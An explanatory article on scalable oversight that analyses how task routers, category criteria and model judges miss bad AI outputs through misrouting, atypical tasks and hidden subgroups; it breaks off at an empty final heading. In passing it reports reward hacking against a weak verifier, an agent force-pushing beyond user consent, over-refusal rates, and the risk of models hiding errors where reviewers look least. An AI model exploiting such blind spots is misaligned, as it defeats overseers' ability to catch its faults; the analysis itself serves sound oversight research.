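# Coarse Task Categories in Scalable Oversight: How Misfiled and Unusual Tasks Escape Scrutiny

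## What scalable oversight is and why it sorts tasks

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI work that is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check directly. The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of research problems that uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. The robot's owner wants to know how happy they would be with the office after inspecting it closely for a few hours. That would take too long to do for every training example, so the designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. This check is usually right, but it gives the wrong result when the robot sweeps the mess under the rug.

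A later paper, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), shifts the emphasis from the reviewer's time to the reviewer's ability. It defines the problem as supervising an AI that may be better than its supervisors at most of what a task requires. Under this definition, a reviewer with plenty of time could still be unable to tell whether an answer is right. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) covers both concerns by describing outputs that are too difficult or too costly for people to verify.

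Much of the research on scalable oversight is about how to judge a single hard piece of work. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. In critique, a model looks for flaws in a proposed answer, and in prover-verifier games, a strong model has to produce solutions that a weaker one can check. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, say there is no documented case of a leading AI lab using such protocols in production. In production, companies use a simpler method on enormous volumes of work. They sort the work into kinds and check each kind by its own rules.

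### Why people cannot check everything

Output grows faster than the supply of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set the goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026 the volume of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) was 3.1 times that of early 2025, while the pool of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from roughly 39% to 21%. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The company was unusually AI-friendly, so other firms may be moving more slowly. Reviewers also run out of attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial in which 1,053 paid testers approved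 or refused the actions of Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, and about 5% once they had already clicked through fifty or more prompts. They had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, which probably made them more careless than they would be at home, but that doesn't easily explain the decline within a session.

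The difficulty of checking AI output also makes oversight harder. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI trained to win human approval will make its remaining mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to notice them, though they do not measure this effect. For now, volume seems the more pressing problem. Bodkin and colleagues expect it to overwhelm reviewers long before AI output becomes too advanced for experts to understand, and the software company's figures are consistent with that.

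### From task to report

An organisation with more work than reviewers can sort the work. Systems differ a good deal in detail, but the arrangement comes down to five steps:

1. A task arrives. It may be a user's request, a post, an action that an agent is about to take or a finished piece of work.
2. A router assigns the task to a category. The router may be a written rule, a model or a person.
3. The category determines the criteria, meaning the tests, rules or scoring guide that apply to everything in it.
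4. A judge, human or model, applies the criteria.
5. The operator adds up the results and reports them category by category.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes safety training at OpenAI in which the category of a user's request determined whether the chatbot should comply, refuse flatly or refuse with some care, and so which rules a grading model applied to its answer. For agent permissions, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of action. Only one tier goes to a classifier (a model that decides whether to allow or block an action) before the action runs. In content moderation, Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech or graphic violence, and a separate system that decides whether to delete the post, demote it or pass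 it to a person. Meta publishes its enforcement figures by policy area in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

None of these systems fits the outline perfectly. The OpenAI system grades answers to train a model rather than to check finished work. At Meta, routing and judging partly overlap, because predicting that a post is hate speech comes close to ruling on it. In all of them, the later steps depend on how a task was sorted, and nobody downstream reconsiders which questions to ask about it.

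### Why sort at all

The alternative is to judge every task on its own merits, and the first objection is that this takes too much work. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, examines the same choice in law. He compares rules, whose content lawmakers fix in advance (drive no faster than 50), with standards, whose content someone works out afterwards (drive with reasonable care). Rules typically take more effort to create, and standards tend to take more effort to apply. A rule is therefore worth the initial effort when it covers many similar cases, and an AI pipeline produces many similar cases. Sorting also lets an operator use a quick test for one category and slow reading for another.

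Sorting tasks also helps with consistency. Two people who send the same request should get the same treatment, and two judges who look at the same output should agree. Mu and colleagues describe the care needed to write instructions specific enough for different human annotators to reach the same judgement. Where the instructions left gaps, some annotators ranking answers to messages about self-harm preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other regions. In *Content or Context Moderation?*, Caplan found a tension at online platforms between judging content in its context and staying consistent at scale. Consistency alone would not have fixed the hotline answers, because a rule to "give the hotline number", written with American users in mind, would have given people elsewhere the same useless number every time.

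The third reason, which gets less attention and may be the hardest to get around, is that criteria have to be written from some cases and tested on others. To tune the instructions for their grading model, Mu and colleagues labelled 518 chatbot answers by hand, 268 as compliance, 132 as flat refusal and 118 as careful refusal. Splitting those 118 into ten finer categories would leave about a dozen in each, too few to tell a grader that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time. Meta says its moderation technology needs thousands of human decisions before it becomes accurate.

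So coarse categories are a sensible response to real shortages, but anyone who draws one up in effect assumes in advance that one set of criteria is valid for everything inside. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* instead treats learning when an easily obtained signal remains valid as part of the task. Anthropic acknowledges the weakness of such assumptions in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, noting that clear rules make violations easier to identify but often fail to anticipate every situation.

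### Two ways past the criteria

Suppose an office uses an AI agent for clerical work, and a router sorts the agent's tasks into "routine" and "sensitive". Routine tasks get a quick automatic test of whether the agent finished, whether the entries are in the right format, and whether the file is in the right place. Sensitive tasks go to a model that reads all of the work and checks whether someone in accounts has confirmed any change to payment details, whether the recipients are entitled to see the document, and whether the agent has removed names and identity numbers.

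A manager asks the agent to update the contact sheet for the cleaning company. The sheet includes the bank account into which the office pays the cleaners, and the agent copies the new number from another supplier's letter. The router has processed hundreds of harmless edits to contact sheets and files this one as routine. The number has the right count of digits and is in the right cell, so it passes, and next month's payment goes to the wrong firm. This is misrouting, because the router assigned the task to a category whose criteria do not suit it. A neighbouring category had suitable criteria, which would have sent the change to accounts.

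The agent prepares a summary of a staff health survey for the heads of department, and the router correctly files it as sensitive. The summary passes because it contains no payment details, its recipients are entitled to see it, and it gives only an average for each department, with no names or identity numbers. But one department has a single employee, so its average is that employee's answers. This is an atypical task. It is in the correct category but differs from the cases the criteria were written for, which were documents that mention people by name.

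A judge can also miss a problem when the task is in the right category and the criteria cover it. For example, an agent might draft a reference letter with the employee's identity number in the footer, and the judge might overlook it even though its list of criteria mentions identity numbers. Anthropic has reported real errors of this kind. On a small test set of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what its user wanted, the company's classifier let 17% through. The criteria covered consent, but in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger and then misjudged whether the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the recorded history of the code.

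Two questions separate these failures. The first is whether the criteria would have caught the fault if the judge had applied them perfectly. If so, the failure is judge error. If not, the second question is whether the criteria of another existing category would have caught it. If they would, the task was misrouted, and if no category had suitable criteria, it was atypical. Each failure needs a different repair. Even a much better judge in the routine queue would still approve the bank account, because the routine test contains no question about bank accounts. A judge free to look beyond the list might spot it, but the office gave up that freedom when it sorted its tasks to reduce cost and improve consistency. A better router would not help with the survey, which was already in the right place.

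The line between misrouted and atypical tasks is less firm than the example suggests, because it depends on which categories exist. If the office adds a category for statistics about small groups, leaving the same survey under "sensitive" counts as misrouting. Similarly, sending code to a shared repository is routine if the repository is private but can be a leak if it is public. Anthropic has since had Claude Code's classifier check the destination first, and a check like this turns the leak from an unusual case of an ordinary action into a separate category.

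### Why nothing looks unchecked

When a human inspector is overworked, unread files pile up where anyone can see them. The office's pipeline gives every task a result, so there is no visible backlog. Its weekly report might show that 940 of 950 routine tasks passed, along with 46 of 50 sensitive ones. The bank account is among the 940 and the survey among the 46. Both passed because the criteria didn't cover what was wrong with them, and the report doesn't distinguish them from the other passes. To find such work, someone has to re-examine the passes using something other than those criteria.

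Real reports have the same gap. The company that He and colleagues studied measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which reflected the speed-up but not the shift of much of the reviewing from people to machines. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence that quality held up. The merge rate also stayed flat, but that is much weaker evidence because the reviewing that decides what gets merged had changed.

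Meta reports that its enforcement in the first half of 2026 was about 91% precise on Facebook and about 92% precise on Instagram. It uses precision to measure over-enforcement, so the figures cover only posts the company acted on and leave out harmful posts it missed. Meta estimates how common those missed posts are with a separate measure, called prevalence, based on samples that reviewers label. In late 2025, the estimated prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to better reviewer training and a changed workflow, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples, rather than to a real increase in such content. If the newer labels are more accurate, the earlier estimate was about a third too low, and readers could not have learned this from the earlier report.

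## How tasks are assigned to categories, and what a wrong assignment costs

When the office's router filed the bank-account change as routine, every later step worked as designed and the payment still went to the wrong firm. In a real system, the damage from a wrong assignment depends on how much the category determines. In the safety training that Mu and colleagues described in 2024, it determines nearly everything. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used the method since the launch of GPT-4. OpenAI has since moved towards "safe-completions", which rely less on sorting requests, but the older design is unusually well documented from end to end.

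### From request to reward

The method is a form of reinforcement learning. A chatbot produces answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common.

Before any scoring, a moderation model sorts users' requests into categories set by a content policy, which covers four areas (erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm). A request for a malicious program falls into one criminal-advice category, and a request to summarise a news story about a crime falls into another. A behaviour policy then assigns one of three response types to each category. The malware request gets a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the chatbot can't help. The news summary request gets "comply". Someone who writes that they want to end their life gets a soft refusal, which acknowledges their distress and encourages them to seek help,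 but gives no method.

The response type determines what counts as a good answer. A grading model judges whether simple statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user", are true of the answer. A soft refusal must encourage the user to seek professional help, which is undesirable in a hard refusal. So if the router puts a suicidal message in the same category as malware requests, a curt apology earns a higher reward than the reply the person needed, even when the grader judges every statement correctly.

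The judgements enter the reward through a simple sum:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

The helpfulness score comes from a separate model trained on human rankings of ordinary answers. Most of the φ values are the grader's probability that one statement about the answer is true, and five are probabilities that the answer belongs to an overall class, from "ideal" to "disallowed". Each φ has a weight w, and there are 20 of these weighted terms for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for "comply". To set the weights, the researchers generated four answers of varying quality to each of about 6,700 prompts and adjusted the weights so that better answers outscored worse ones by a margin. The response type determines which answers count as better, so a mislabelled prompt can distort the weights as well as the scores.

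Larger grading models were much more accurate. Average accuracy on the hand-labelled answers was 43.8% for the smallest grader, 68.1% and 74.8% for the next two, and 93.6% for the largest, which was about the size of GPT-4. Even the largest was right only 82.9% of the time about whether an answer fully complied with the request.

Mu and colleagues rate the trained chatbot with an F1 score, which combines the share of answers free of unsafe content with the share of safe requests that the chatbot did not refuse. In their human evaluation, rule-based rewards scored 97.1 and training on human safety feedback scored 91.7. The gain came entirely from fewer needless refusals. The chatbot trained on human feedback gave no unsafe answers in this test but refused about 15% of safe requests, while the one trained with rule-based rewards gave about 3% unsafe answers and refused about 3% of safe requests.

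### How good the labels were

The appendix reports how well the moderation model sorted the requests, which the grader's accuracy and the F1 score do not measure. It compares automatic labels with human ones on the same prompts, 5,871 of them in the training set. People agreed with 85% of the automatic "comply" labels, 90% of the hard-refusal labels and 96% of the soft-refusal labels. Mu and colleagues did not train a second chatbot with the same rewards and corrected labels, so how the disagreements affected the chatbot is unknown.

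These rates show how many of the prompts in each automatic category belong there, but for oversight it matters more how many of the prompts that deserve a refusal end up in another category. The published totals are enough to estimate this. People marked 3,192 of the training prompts for a hard or soft refusal. The agreement rates imply that the automatic labels gave about 450 of these, or 14%, a different response type, and that nearly all of them were labeled "comply".

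If the human labels are right, that is a large error in the permissive direction, yet the chatbot turned out fairly safe. Part of the reason may be that disallowed content counts against an answer under all three response types, so working malware loses reward even when the request is filed under "comply". Training also draws on thousands of prompts, and a model can learn the general pattern despite some contrary examples. A pipeline that checks finished work gives each misrouted task one final verdict, so correct verdicts on other tasks can't offset a mistake.

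### A verifier for every domain

Recent training systems also use this design well outside safety. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a technical report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University on models that work with images and text, describes a separate verifier (a program or model that checks answers) for each domain, including mathematics, charts and text recognition. It illustrates why the verifiers need to differ with "43" and "43.0", which are the same answer to a maths problem but different answers when the task is to copy out the text in an image. A wrong answer to a text-recognition task can therefore pass if the task goes to the maths verifier, and a right answer to a maths problem can lose reward if the problem goes to the text-recognition verifier. The chart verifier allows small numerical errors except in years, where a tolerance of even 1% would accept 2005 in place of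 2020.

The same report shows that weak criteria in one category can harm performance in others. In one training run, the verifier for questions about several images was poor, and the model learned answers that repeatedly fooled it. After about 150 steps, the model's results on science and maths benchmarks dropped sharply, although the verifier for those subjects was carefully tuned. In a pilot experiment, a model answered a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and got a high reward. The criteria were at fault here, not the sorting, but misrouted tasks are also judged by criteria that are weak for them, so regular misrouting during training might cause similar problems.

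Sorting tasks into categories can take almost no work during training. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled 92,000 problems in six domains and assigned each problem a verifier based on its source dataset. Programs are run against test cases, maths answers are checked with matching rules, and science answers are compared with a reference answer by a small model. A deployed pipeline, however, usually has to work out the category from the request itself.

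### How often routers go wrong

Few studies measure how accurately tasks are assigned to categories. In *ORACLE*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2026) built a router for a mixed stream of agent work: software repairs, customer-service requests and command-line tasks. The router converts each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the verifier whose five example requests have the closest average. It chose the right verifier for 98.0% of software repairs, 99.0% of customer-service tasks, and 93.6% and 97.4% of two sets of command-line tasks. With one example per verifier instead of five, accuracy on the command-line tasks fell to 76%. These tasks come from separate benchmarks and look quite different from one another, so telling a sensitive edit to a contact sheet from a routine one is probably harder.

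This system errs on the strict side. A verifier that checks for a software patch fails every customer-service task, because those tasks don't produce patches. Raj and colleagues wanted their system to learn from the verdicts which AI model to use for which task. When the patch verifier judged every task, the system did no better on customer service than choosing models at random, whereas with a suitable verifier it gained 8.9 percentage points. An operator would probably notice a 100% failure rate. A verifier that passed every task would have taught the system just as little, but the error would have been harder to notice because the reported results would have looked excellent.

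In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring the effect of routing errors. In their system, a language model reads each instruction and chooses whether to check the answers for factual accuracy, for compliance with explicit constraints such as a word limit, or for both. The system then picks the better of two answers. With an ideal choice of checks, its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 76.7%, from 68.2% to 70.1% and from 75.5% to 77.5% on three benchmarks, so routing mistakes had lowered accuracy by about two to four points. Removing the constraint check altogether lowered accuracy by 15 points on the benchmark built around constraints, but raised it by 1.6 points on one that mainly tests facts. An unsuitable check can apparently lower accuracy even when it runs alongside a suitable one.

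### The arithmetic of a misfiled task

These studies report how often a router is right, or how the whole system scores. An overseer wants to know how many bad outputs get through, and that takes three quantities:

total miss rate = Σⱼ Σₖ (bⱼ × rⱼₖ × mⱼₖ)

Here j is the category a task belongs in and k is the one the router assigns. bⱼ is the share of all bad outputs that come from category j, rⱼₖ is the chance that the router sends a task from j to k, and mⱼₖ is the share of bad outputs from j that the criteria of k miss. The sum runs over every pair of categories, including those where j = k and the routing is correct.

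Suppose, with invented numbers, that the office's pipeline handles 10,000 tasks. Of these, 500 are sensitive, and 50 of the 500 have bad outputs. To keep things simple, no routine task has one. The router sends 4% of the sensitive tasks to "routine" and makes no other error. The sensitive criteria miss 5% of bad outputs and the routine criteria miss 90%. The expected misses are then:

- among correctly routed tasks, 50 × 0.96 × 0.05 = 2.4
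- among misrouted tasks, 50 × 0.04 × 0.90 = 1.8

That makes 4.2 misses out of 50 bad outputs, a miss rate of 8.4%. Only 20 of the 10,000 tasks are misrouted, so the router is 99.8% accurate, yet misrouting causes 1.8 of the 4.2 misses. A perfect router would prevent only 1.7 of those 1.8, because the sensitive criteria would still miss 5% of the bad outputs that are now misrouted. If the office bought a much better judge that cut the sensitive criteria's miss rate from 5% to 1%, the total would fall only to about 2.3 misses, and misrouting would cause nearly four-fifths of them.

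Accuracy is the wrong measure of a router because it weights every task equally and counts errors in either direction the same. The table compares four routers for the same office.

| Router | Accuracy | Tasks under sensitive criteria | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 100% | 500 | 2.5 |
| Sends 20 sensitive tasks to "routine" | 99.8% | 480 | 4.2 |
| Sends 200 routine tasks to "sensitive" | 98% | 700 | 2.5 |
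| Sends everything to "routine" | 95% | 0 | 45 |

The third router makes ten times as many errors as the second but lets fewer bad outputs through. The fourth is useless even though it is 95% accurate. Errors towards the lenient category matter more for safety and are harder to discover. Someone may complain about the delay when a harmless task takes extra time in the sensitive queue, but a dangerous task in the routine queue comes back marked as a pass.

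Strict errors can also cause misses, because they add work. The third router gives the sensitive judge 40% more work. If that judge is a person, the extra reading may wear down their attention, as it seems to have done with Anthropic's paid testers. If the miss rate of the sensitive criteria rose from 5% to 9% as a result, the office would expect 4.5 misses, more than with the lenient router. A category can also be lenient towards one kind of task and strict about another. The maths verifier is lenient towards text recognition because of what it ignores there, but it may be perfectly strict about maths.

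The formula also assumes that the router misroutes tasks with good and bad outputs at the same rate. If the tasks that go wrong are also unusual ones that the router is more likely to misroute, the relevant rⱼₖ is the misrouting rate among tasks with bad outputs, which could be much higher than the overall rate. Suppose 5 of the 20 misrouted tasks had bad outputs, instead of the expected 2. The router's accuracy would still be 99.8%, but expected misses would rise from 4.2 to 6.75.

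Applying the formula to a real system requires labelled examples of bad work from each category, judged by the criteria of every category they might be assigned to. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) does part of this by comparing automatic answer-checkers with human labels in each category and picking the most accurate one. But it chooses and tests the checkers on the same labels, which probably makes the chosen checkers look more accurate than they are.

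### Somewhere to put the doubtful cases

A router that can choose only among existing categories will misfile anything that fits none of them. *Qwen Goes Brrr* (2026) gives an analogous example from document search rather than oversight. A system for answering questions about Ukrainian documents assigned each question to a domain and then searched only that domain's documents. It ranked first on a public leaderboard with two domains, but fell to fifth on the final test, which added a third, because it could not recover after sending a question to the wrong set of documents.

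The usual remedy is a fallback category for tasks that the router cannot place with confidence. In the formula, the fallback is another destination k with its own miss rate, so its criteria matter a great deal. Some fallbacks are general, like the all-purpose rubric in *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026), and may lack a question that an unusual task needs. Others are deliberately strict. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* describes a system that sorts users rather than tasks. When the system cannot estimate someone's age with confidence, ChatGPT defaults to the under-18 version, and adults have to correct the mistake. OpenAI announced the rollout in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026).

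Suppose the office's router sends 300 doubtful tasks to a careful fallback judge that misses 10% of bad outputs. Of the 300 tasks, 290 are harmless and routine, and 10 are sensitive tasks that the router would otherwise have misfiled. The 300 careful readings reduce expected misses from 4.2 to 3.4. That may be worthwhile if a miss means a leaked health survey, but not if it means a typing error.

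The result also depends on whether the router's confidence is lower when it is likely to be wrong. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tests a related arrangement, in which a small, fast judge sends its least certain cases to a stronger one. On one benchmark the pair came within a point of the stronger judge's accuracy, but only by sending it 80% of the cases. On another, the small judge sent 67% and the pair still fell five points short. The confidence of one small judge, Kev-4B, was a poor guide to its mistakes. When one of its wrong verdicts on the second benchmark was compared with one of its right ones, its confidence was lower in the wrong one only 63–66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Two other small judges did clearly better.

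A fallback for uncertain cases does not catch confident mistakes. Defaulting to the under-18 version when in doubt does not protect a 15-year-old whom the system confidently classifies as 30. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's age detection at times classified about 12% of minors as adults.

*SkillChain* (2026), which describes an image-based shopping assistant, relies partly on the judge to correct for wrong assignments. When a request doesn't quite fit its category, the judge has to mark the assistant down for following the category's rules rigidly and favour answers in which it works out what the user wanted. This restores some of the freedom that sorting takes away, but makes judging somewhat less consistent. The judge also has to notice that the task is in the wrong category, which is hard when the output looks correct, as with a contact sheet that has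 a correctly formatted account number in the right cell.

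## How a good average hides a failing group

Even when the router sends every task to the criteria written for its category, the category may contain a group of similar tasks on which the criteria, or the judge applying them, nearly always fail. If the group is small, the category's score hardly changes. Researchers in medical imaging call this hidden stratification. A class contains unlabelled subgroups, and a model does much worse on some of them than on the class as a whole.

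### What a 4.5% miss rate can contain

A category's miss rate is the weighted average of its subgroups' miss rates:

category miss rate = Σ₉ (w₉ × m₉), summed over the subgroups g

Here m_g is the miss rate in subgroup g, and w_g is that subgroup's share of the category's bad outputs. The shares add up to 1, so a subgroup with 2% of the bad outputs can add at most two percentage points to the category's miss rate, even if all of them get through.

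Take an invented category called "routine file edits". Of these edits, 2% change deployment settings, which control how a program runs once people are using it. The rest change things like wording and layout. Assume that bad edits are equally common in both groups, and that oversight misses 80% of the bad settings edits and 3% of the other bad edits. Then:

0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 3% = 1.6% + 2.94% ≈ 4.5%

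A 4.5% miss rate would not alarm an operator who expected 3% or 4%. But if the category handles 10,000 edits and 500 of them are bad, oversight misses about 23 bad edits, and 8 of those are settings edits. Settings edits are therefore 2% of the work but about 35% of the misses, and they probably account for more of the harm, because a wrong setting can take a service offline.

The average can even improve while the subgroup gets worse. Suppose a new judge misses only 2% of ordinary bad edits but all of the bad settings edits. The category's miss rate falls to just under 4%, so the operator has a reason to keep the new judge.

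A random audit may not help much. An audit of 100 edits contains two settings edits on average, and has about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of containing none. An auditor who sees two good settings edits learns very little. Only one edit in 1,000 is a bad settings edit, so an audit of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Auditors would have to check about 3,000 edits to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

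Assuming that bad edits are equally common in both groups simplifies the calculation, but agents are much better at some kinds of work than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the October estimate as 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The estimate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. Those two figures cover 1 August to 18 October and may include tasks of other lengths, so the 46% is not simply their average. The 46% is up from 23% in March, but The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise.

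These figures measure how well agents work, not how well anyone checks them, but they affect how much each kind of task should count toward a category's miss rate. Suppose a category contained equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks, and every failure counted as a bad output. The agents' average success rate would be 52%, which describes neither kind of work, and serving code would account for 78% of the bad outputs. Weighting the two kinds by their share of tasks would give monitoring far too much influence on the miss rate. In the file-edit example, if settings edits were five times as likely to be bad as other edits, the category's miss rate would be about 10% instead of 4.5%. The settings edits would do more damage, but the operator would be more likely to notice the problem.

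### The patients without a drain

The best-known measurements come from X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that looks for 14 conditions in chest X-rays, including a collapsed lung. They scored it by ROC AUC, the chance that it ranks a random image with a given condition above a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

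The model scored 0.87 overall on collapsed lungs, with 0.94 on patients who had a chest drain and 0.77 on those who did not. A chest drain is the usual treatment, so the model did worse on the untreated patients, who were in more danger. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain. With those proportions, the weighted average would be 0.91, and the study does not explain the difference from 0.87. The drain is easy to see, and the model had apparently learned to use it as a sign of the condition. A radiologist found the gap by looking through the model's mistakes and noticing how many of the missed cases had no drain.

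Another model detected 98.1% of hip fractures, but only 90.0% of subtle fractures and 91.1% of cervical ones, which are in the neck of the thigh bone. The test set contained 643 fractures, so the model missed about 12. Roughly four of the missed fractures were among the 38 subtle ones, which made up 6% of the test set's fractures.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues propose four causes. A subgroup may be rare, its labels may be less accurate, or the signs that distinguish it may be subtle. The model may also rely on something that usually accompanies the right answer without being part of it, as with the drain. Rarity alone does not determine how well the model performs. In an existing set of bone and joint X-rays labeled only as normal or abnormal, images with metal hardware were fairly rare (11%), yet the model scored 0.98 on them, probably because a metal plate is hard to overlook. Degenerative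 joint disease was much more common (43%), but the model scored only 0.76 on it. Only 60% of those cases had originally been labeled abnormal.

The study did not cover oversight of AI work, but all four causes have plausible counterparts there. The examples used to tune a judge may include few settings edits. Reviewers who didn't understand the settings may have marked bad ones as acceptable. The judge would then learn their mistake and be scored as correct for repeating it on the test set. A harmful change may be as small as a single digit. The judge may also have learned to favour edits with a clear written explanation, which usually accompanies careful work but is easy to attach to a wrong setting.

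### Too few examples, or too little information

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) offers a simple model of how such gaps arise. Each case has several yes-or-no attributes that together shape the classifier's input, but the label depends on only some of them. In a benchmark of bird photographs, for instance, one attribute is whether the bird is a land bird or a water bird, and another is whether the background is land or water. The label records only the type of bird, so there are two labels but four subgroups.

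In the training photographs, 95% of the birds appear against the matching background. Ordinary training minimises average error, which a classifier can keep low by relying partly on the background. On this benchmark, ordinary training produced 97.3% accuracy overall but 63.3% on the worst subgroup. When the task was to tell blond from non-blond people in photographs, accuracy was 95.7% overall but 40.3% on the worst subgroup. The classifier did poorly on blond men, who made up only 6% of the blond faces.

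In theory, the gap can be arbitrarily wide. Sohoni and colleagues construct a family of examples in which a rare subgroup makes up a share α of each class. As α shrinks, the worst-subgroup accuracy of a model trained to minimise average loss falls towards zero in proportion to α. A model trained to minimise the loss on the worst subgroup stays close to 100% accurate there, with an error that shrinks in proportion to α, but this training requires a subgroup label for every example.

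A classifier can do badly on a subgroup for two reasons, which call for different repairs. With imbalance, the information needed for the right answer is available, but ordinary training doesn't teach the classifier to use it because few examples depend on it. With inherent hardness, even the best possible classifier does badly because the subgroup closely resembles cases with the opposite label. The blond faces look like a case of imbalance. Training with the true subgroup labels raised accuracy on the worst subgroup from 40.3% to 89.3%, while overall accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.8%. A skin-cancer dataset looks more like inherent hardness. The classifier's AUC was 0.957 overall but 0.875 when the benign cases were limited to lesions that had needed laboratory examination, and training with subgroup labels left the 0.875 unchanged. Clinicians had also found those lesions hard to diagnose.

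The two causes matter for oversight because the judge, like the image classifier, assigns labels, in this case "acceptable" and "unacceptable". If it misses bad settings edits because it has seen few of them, more examples should help. If it misses them because nothing in the file shows which setting is right, more examples won't be enough, and the judge needs more information, such as a record of what the live system requires.

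### Uneven judges

Recent tests of language models as judges show similar gaps. *RewardBench 2* (2025) is a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers in six subsets, including one on precise instructions such as answering without the letter u. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested a judge on 485 of the benchmark's tasks, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the judge chose the preferred answer.

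| Tasks | Comparisons | Neutral criterion | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 970 | 86% | 80% |
| Precise instructions | 154 | 59% | 38% |
| All others | 816 | 91% | 88% |

The judge passed the researchers' preset overall standard under both criteria. It made 63 fewer correct choices with the stricter wording, and 33 of those losses were on the precise instructions, which made up only 16% of the comparisons. An operator looking at the total would have seen a modest drop of six or seven points. Ties counted as failures, so 38% does not mean that the judge usually preferred the worse answer. The test covered one model, and Usami and colleagues give the subset figures without margins of error. They could calculate those figures only because the subset was already labelled in the benchmark.

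Averaging over the questions in a rubric can cause the same problem. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared five model judges with human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The judges' agreement with people was 88% of the level of agreement among people on whether an answer met the checkable requirements of its task, but only 66% on hallucinations and 58% on whether the language was acceptable. The answers, judges and raters were the same for every question, so a single agreement figure for the whole rubric would have hidden the questions on which the judges did poorly.

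Adding a second judge and looking for disagreements can miss weak spots, because judges can share a blind spot. On the acceptability of the language, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did (a correlation of 0.356, against 0.357), but their correlation with people was only 0.207. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, give the example of a pitch for a tutoring company in China. Leading models from 2025 gave it more than 9 out of 10 for its formatting and persuasive projections, and all of them overlooked that China had banned such businesses in 2021. The pitch was an atypical task, since a checklist for good writing is unlikely to cover whether a business is legal.

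Song and colleagues also show how averaging makes judges look more reliable than they are on individual outputs. When three judges ranked 32 models by their average scores over 100 writing tasks, the rankings correlated at about 0.99, but the judges' scores for individual outputs correlated at only 0.72. The averages are good enough for choosing between models, but an overseer has to decide about one output at a time.

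Disagreement between judges can be concentrated in a few kinds of failure. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two passes of model judges that sorted 600 outputs by type of reasoning failure. The two passes agreed on 71.3% of outputs overall and on 90.3% of those with no failure. Agreement was 7.7% for needless extra work after the right answer, and zero for an early mistake that spreads unnoticed through later steps. Low agreement shows that at least one pass was often wrong. High agreement is weaker evidence that the judges were right, because two judges that each approve a random 95% of outputs will agree about 90% of the time without reading anything. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends measures that correct for chance agreement. Its judges agreed fairly well on whether an answer was a refusal and much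 less on whether it was culturally sensitive.

Some apparent gaps will be accidents of measurement. If a category has 50 subgroups with 20 bad outputs each, and the true miss rate is 5% in all of them, about four subgroups will still show a miss rate of 15% or more by chance. Unequal comparisons can also mislead. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that model judges appeared to beat people on contested items, but that people led overall on all three benchmarks once both were compared on equal terms. A bad subgroup score is a reason to collect more examples from that subgroup before redesigning anything.

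### What a guarantee can cover

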